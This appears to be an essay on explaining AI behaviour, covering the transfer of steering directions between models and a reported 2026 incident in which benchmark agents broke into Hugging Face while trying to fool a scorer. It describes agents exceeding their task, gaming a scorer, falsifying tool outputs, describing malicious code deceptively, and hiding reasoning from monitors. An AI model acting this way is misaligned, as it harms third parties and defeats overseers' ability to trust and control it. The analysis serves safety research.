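A researcher who moves a tool to another model may not know what the tool detects. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) applies a problem raised by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. If a brain state usually occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when they see a horse in poor light, its causes alone don't settle whether it represents only dogs or also dimly lit horses. Likewise, a correctness direction might respond to whether an answer is true or to whether it sounds like a textbook. Success on a second model does little to settle which. If correct answers also sound like textbooks in the questions used to define the tool, it will still confuse the two in the new model.

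Landau and Keren think that what an internal state represents depends partly on how the rest of the system uses it. The refusal direction is better supported in this respect, because adding it changes what a model does. Armstrong and colleagues say its transfer is evidence that the two models have corresponding mechanisms. That seems too strong, because the map predicts the target model's activations on the prompts that define the direction. If the predictions are good, the rebuilt direction will be close to the target's own, whatever the original direction did in the source model.

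Mistral-7B declined at most 20% of harmless requests when the researchers added its own refusal direction, too few for them to use it as a target. They still used it as a source, and with the full set of added prompts, every run from every source recovered at least 67% of the target's effect. A direction that hardly worked in Mistral-7B therefore worked well in other models. This shows that the models distinguish the same kinds of request in linearly related ways, but not that they use the distinction in the same way.

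The researcher could still understand something by studying the transfer. If she knows why coverage matters, she can work out that ARC questions without answers will not be enough and that answers from another dataset should help. She can say what would happen if the prompts were different, so she understands why the tool transfers. Her understanding is of how the models' activations correspond, and she could have it without knowing how either model finds an answer.

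That gap would matter if engineers tried to transfer the test-awareness direction from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to a later model. They would need both prompts that resemble tests and ordinary prompts, and a good coverage score would suggest that they had enough of each. But the score depends almost entirely on the source model's activations. If the later model had learned to recognise tests by a clue that the source model did not detect, the score could be close to 1 even though the transferred direction missed that clue.

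## Explaining the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a command line and writing out its reasoning as it goes. The investigators explained the break-in by asking what the agents were trying to do and what they believed, rather than by tracing features or circuits.

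The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some tasks are impossible because the specified flaw gives no access to the flag. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 used a message board that some agents had improvised, and about 700 of those 1,200 joined the attack.

### What the agents were after

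Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they found in six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates the risks of AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files from the board. To check whether the transcripts were nearly complete, they picked 100 messages at random and found the point where an agent wrote the message for 93 of them.

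Many transcripts run to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. This was one of the two models in the attack, though it ran only about 5% of the agents. An internal research model ran the rest. For the question of motive, Sol examined 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, tagged every motive that each expressed, and then picked a main one:

| Motive | Agents expressing it, out of 100 | Share with this as main motive |
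|---|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 | about 60% |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 | roughly 30% |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 | not given |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 | not given |
| Helping other agents | 21 | not given |

The agents' interest in the scorer came from a mistake. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without exploiting the program. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the flags. Instead, they looked for ways to fool the scorer and hoped that records stored at Hugging Face would show how it worked.

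A true explanation can therefore cite an agent's false belief, provided the agent acted on it. Elgin's felicitous falsehoods are different because the falsehood is in the account the investigator uses.

Other accounts give a different motive. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents were looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's technical report also says they tried to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues have the better argument, since many agents were already very confident that their task was impossible and so had little reason to expect a solution. But Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check Sol's tags carefully, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart. An agent that opens the record of an earlier attempt may be looking for a solution, a clue about the scorer, or both.

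Sol also read the transcripts leniently, often adopting the agent's point of view. When one agent described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code in harmless-sounding terms, Sol's summary didn't make clear that the description was deceptive. The 60% figure is therefore a rough estimate.

Some evidence about the agents' motives doesn't depend on interpreting the transcripts. OpenAI found that no model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. This strongly suggests that agents turned to the board because they were stuck, but they could equally have been looking for solutions or for clues about the scorer.

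### Reasons as patterns and as causes

The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this way of explaining behaviour the intentional stance. Someone who takes it treats a system as rational, works out what it should believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act accordingly. Most people play against a chess computer this way. They can't follow its circuits or its program, but they can expect it to take an undefended queen. Dennett thinks that if this strategy predicts a system's behaviour reliably and in enough detail, then the system really has beliefs and desires, even if nobody has found them inside it.

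By this standard, the investigators' explanation is good to the extent that it predicts what the agents did. It fits one episode well. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating research hoped that Hugging Face's systems might also be running the programs that the agents had to exploit. It sent other agents to look for a connection. They found none, and it then seemed to lose interest in the attack, as anyone who knew its aim could have predicted. However, its transcript ends shortly afterwards, so it may just have run out of budget.

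Dennett accepts that two different sets of beliefs and desires may sometimes predict a system's behaviour equally well, with no further fact to settle which is right. An agent might be such a case if it would have opened the same records whether it was looking for solutions or for clues.

Donald Davidson set a stricter standard in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), where he argued that a reason explains an action only if it caused the action. A person can have a reason for doing something, and do it, without doing it for that reason. Suppose a woman opens a window when the room is stuffy and a band is playing outside. She likes fresh air and she likes the band, but she may have opened the window only to hear the music. Sol's tags mostly list reasons the agents had. The claim that 60% acted mainly to learn about the scorer is about causes, so it needs more support.

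The transcripts show that a consideration can appear in an agent's reasoning and have little effect. Agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some asked whether it was ethical, but these concerns rarely stopped them. One wrote, "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." In a few cases, such concerns did affect what agents did. One agent was considering emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and first asked the board for consent. Another agent objected that the email would be social engineering, and the first apparently dropped the idea.

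Davidson later gave an example in which a reason causes an action in the wrong way. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope, and the thought of letting go unnerves him so much that he loosens his grip. His desire caused the other man's fall, but he didn't let go in order to satisfy it. Experiments on an agent's reasoning have a similar problem. If deleting a thought stops the agent from attacking, the thought may have been its reason, or the deletion may just have disrupted the agent, much as random directions stopped Syed's models from adding unwanted code.

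### Looking for beliefs inside the model

Grzankowski (2024) argues in *Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability* that we can't tell from behaviour alone what kind of process produced it. He criticises a study in which Microsoft researchers inferred intelligence in GPT-4 from its answers to well-chosen prompts. When a child passes a psychological test, we can reasonably conclude that she is thinking much as an adult would, because we know that children's and adults' brains are alike. We have no such background knowledge about language models. The same caution applies to inferring motives. When an agent writes "Damn" after spoiling its chances, the word is weaker evidence of frustration than it would be from a person.

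Grzankowski illustrates the point with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. Investigators questioned Hans with and without a crowd, with and without blinders, and with different people asking. His success depended on whether the questioner knew the answer, so he was evidently picking up unintended cues. Grzankowski concludes that researchers should look inside language models, using mechanistic interpretability. But his example also shows how much researchers can learn without looking inside, since the investigators refuted the arithmetic explanation by changing the conditions, without examining the horse's brain. The METR and Redwood team had a detailed record of behaviour but could not vary the conditions in this way.

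David Chalmers proposes looking for an AI system's reasons directly. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he asks researchers to describe a system's internal workings in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that it is raining or wanting a door to be open. The central challenge, as he sees it, is "thought logging", which means building a tool that records all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. For an agent in the attack, the log might include these entries:

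- **Goal:** the scorer accepts my flag.
- **Belief:** the scorer will read my transcript.
- **Belief:** Hugging Face has records that show how the scorer works.

Current tools fall well short of this. Sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts, and a feature for "scorer" could be active whether a model believes the scorer will read its transcript, doubts it or is only considering the possibility. Chalmers also discusses written reasoning as a source for such a log, but that reasoning can leave out attitudes that affect what the system does.

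A working thought log would combine the two kinds of explanation. It would give reasons, as the investigators did, but would base them on internal states that researchers could change. Researchers could then test whether changing the belief about the scorer changed what the agent did. Dennett might regard such a log as unnecessary if the agent's behaviour was already predictable, but it would be very useful for answering Davidson's question of which of several reasons caused an action.

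### Whether written reasoning shows the real causes

Until someone builds a thought log, the best evidence about an agent's reasons is its chain of thought. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes this as a model's "thinking aloud" in text. OpenAI has examined its agents' chains of thought much more closely since the incident. A model's account of itself can be wrong. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, wrongly said that it had carried the 1 to add 36 and 59. Haiku gave that account after answering, whereas a chain of thought comes before the answer and may help to produce it.

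Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models the same multiple-choice questions with and without a hint. One kind of hint attributed an answer to a Stanford professor, and another put the answer in the question's metadata. If a model switched to the suggested answer with the hint, the hint had very probably caused the switch. The researchers then checked whether the model's chain of thought acknowledged using the hint. Averaged over six kinds of hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

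They also trained a model in settings where following a hint to a wrong answer earned a reward. It learned to follow the hint on more than 99% of prompts, but in most of these settings it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. This result complicates any explanation of the Hugging Face agents, because OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the internal research model for cheating. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got access to the original, copied it and received the reward. A habit learned this way might affect a model's behaviour without appearing in its reasoning.

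A model can easily use a hint in a multiple-choice question without writing anything down, but an attack that takes days is hard to carry out that way. In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind distinguish reasoning that only rationalises an answer the model would have given anyway from reasoning that is part of the computation, because the task is too hard for the model without it. In the second case, they found that models could hide what they were doing only with considerable help.

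The reasoning in the Hugging Face transcripts was probably mostly of the second kind, since the agents used it to interpret results, divide up work and choose their next steps. They also had little reason to disguise it, because they seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at it. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents that planned to manipulate their reasoning and found none. The record of the agents' actions is less trustworthy in one respect, because at least 96 transcripts contain tool outputs that agents had deliberately falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

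This makes the transcripts better evidence of the agents' plans than of why they adopted them. An agent needs many written steps to carry out an attack, but it may need very few to decide that cheating is worthwhile. If training had already given the model a strong tendency to cheat when stuck, the sentence about the scorer might explain why it chose Hugging Face but not why it cheated at all.

Investigators may also have less evidence in future. In September 2026, OpenAI said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become less monitorable, meaning that someone who reads it is less able to tell what the model is doing. This can happen because the reasoning omits more or becomes harder to read, and either would weaken an explanation that relies on that reasoning.

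### Telling a true explanation from a plausible story

A plausible story about the agents fits what they wrote and did. A true explanation by reasons must also say correctly what they would have done if their reasons had been different. Researchers could test this in a sealed copy of ExploitGym with a stand-in for Hugging Face. They would need to change one possible reason at a time:

| Change | If agents mainly want to learn about the scorer | If they mainly want solutions | If they mainly follow other agents |
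|---|---|---|---|
| Give them the full code of a scorer that does read transcripts | Fewer attack | Little change | Little change |
| Convince them that the site has no solutions | Little change | Fewer attack | Little change |
| Hide from them that others are attacking | Little change | Little change | Fewer attack |

The scorer in the first row has to be strict. If agents learned that it checked only the flag, they could submit the flags they already had without needing a solution, so the attack would stop under either of the first two explanations. The third change should leave agents with the same tools and information, since losing those could also reduce attacks. Real agents probably have mixed motives, in which case the size of each effect would show how much each motive matters.

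A second experiment could test whether an agent's written reasoning influenced its decision to attack. Researchers would stop the agent just before it joined the attack, remove the passage about the scorer from its reasoning and rerun it many times from that point. As a control, they would remove an unrelated passage of the same length. If the agent attacked just as often without the passage about the scorer and gave some other justification, that passage was probably a rationalisation.

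The most convincing result would be a new action that makes sense given the changed belief. An agent that comes to believe the scorer checks only the flag should submit the flag. Merely disrupting the agent might stop the attack, but would be unlikely to make it submit the flag. With a tool like the one Chalmers describes, researchers could change the belief inside the model and look for the same result. This would connect the explanation by reasons with the kind of intervention that supports a mechanistic explanation.

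Nobody has done these experiments on the model that ran most of the agents. Wijk and colleagues could not query it, and OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted researchers' access. In the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, one reader complains that the investigators apparently could not run any experiments that remove one factor at a time. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played the smaller part, is still available, so researchers could at least begin with it.

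In preliminary experiments with an evaluation built after the incident, OpenAI ran models with the instructions and software that it uses in its products. This could reduce their tendency to break into systems outside the task more than a hundredfold. The behaviour therefore depends heavily on the setting, but the result doesn't distinguish between the motives. The instructions tell a model to stay within bounds, and an agent told this might hold back whatever its motive.

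### Do reasons carry over better than circuits?

An explanation by reasons is easy to apply to another agent because it leaves out how the agent works. Two models with different circuits could both believe that a scorer will read their transcripts. In Marr's terms, the explanation is close to the computational level, where systems with different algorithms can have the same problem to solve. A researcher who had found a circuit for the belief about the scorer in one of OpenAI's models would have to look for it again in the other.

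The general part of the explanation, however, does carry over to other cases. OpenAI reports that during a training run in May, an agent searched Hugging Face for a file it needed for its task and couldn't find elsewhere. That account doesn't involve any belief about a strict scorer. But in both the May incident and the July attack, an agent was stuck, kept going and looked for help outside its task. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, Anthropic has also reported incidents in which its agents escaped their test environments to cheat. Someone who understood the July attack would have good reason to check any new agent's test for impossible tasks.

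That is a useful warning, but it doesn't reliably predict what a particular agent will do. One agent in the July test saw what the others were doing, called it malicious and decided to stay away, although it was in much the same situation as the hundreds that joined. The explanation by reasons doesn't account for this difference. It is also so easy to extend to new cases that people may not notice when it is wrong. If a different company's agent breaks out of a test, "it wanted a better score" will sound right even if it is wrong, just as a network that adds on circles could easily be mistaken for another clock.

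The investigators also don't explain why the agents had these goals. This limits the depth of their account in Hitchcock and Woodward's sense, because it indicates what the agents might have done with different beliefs but not what they would have done after different training, which was outside the investigation's scope. OpenAI partly answers the training question with its finding that cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the internal model. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to establish both the motives behind an incident and how training and deployment produced them. An engineer needs to know both to decide whether to retrain a model or change its instructions.
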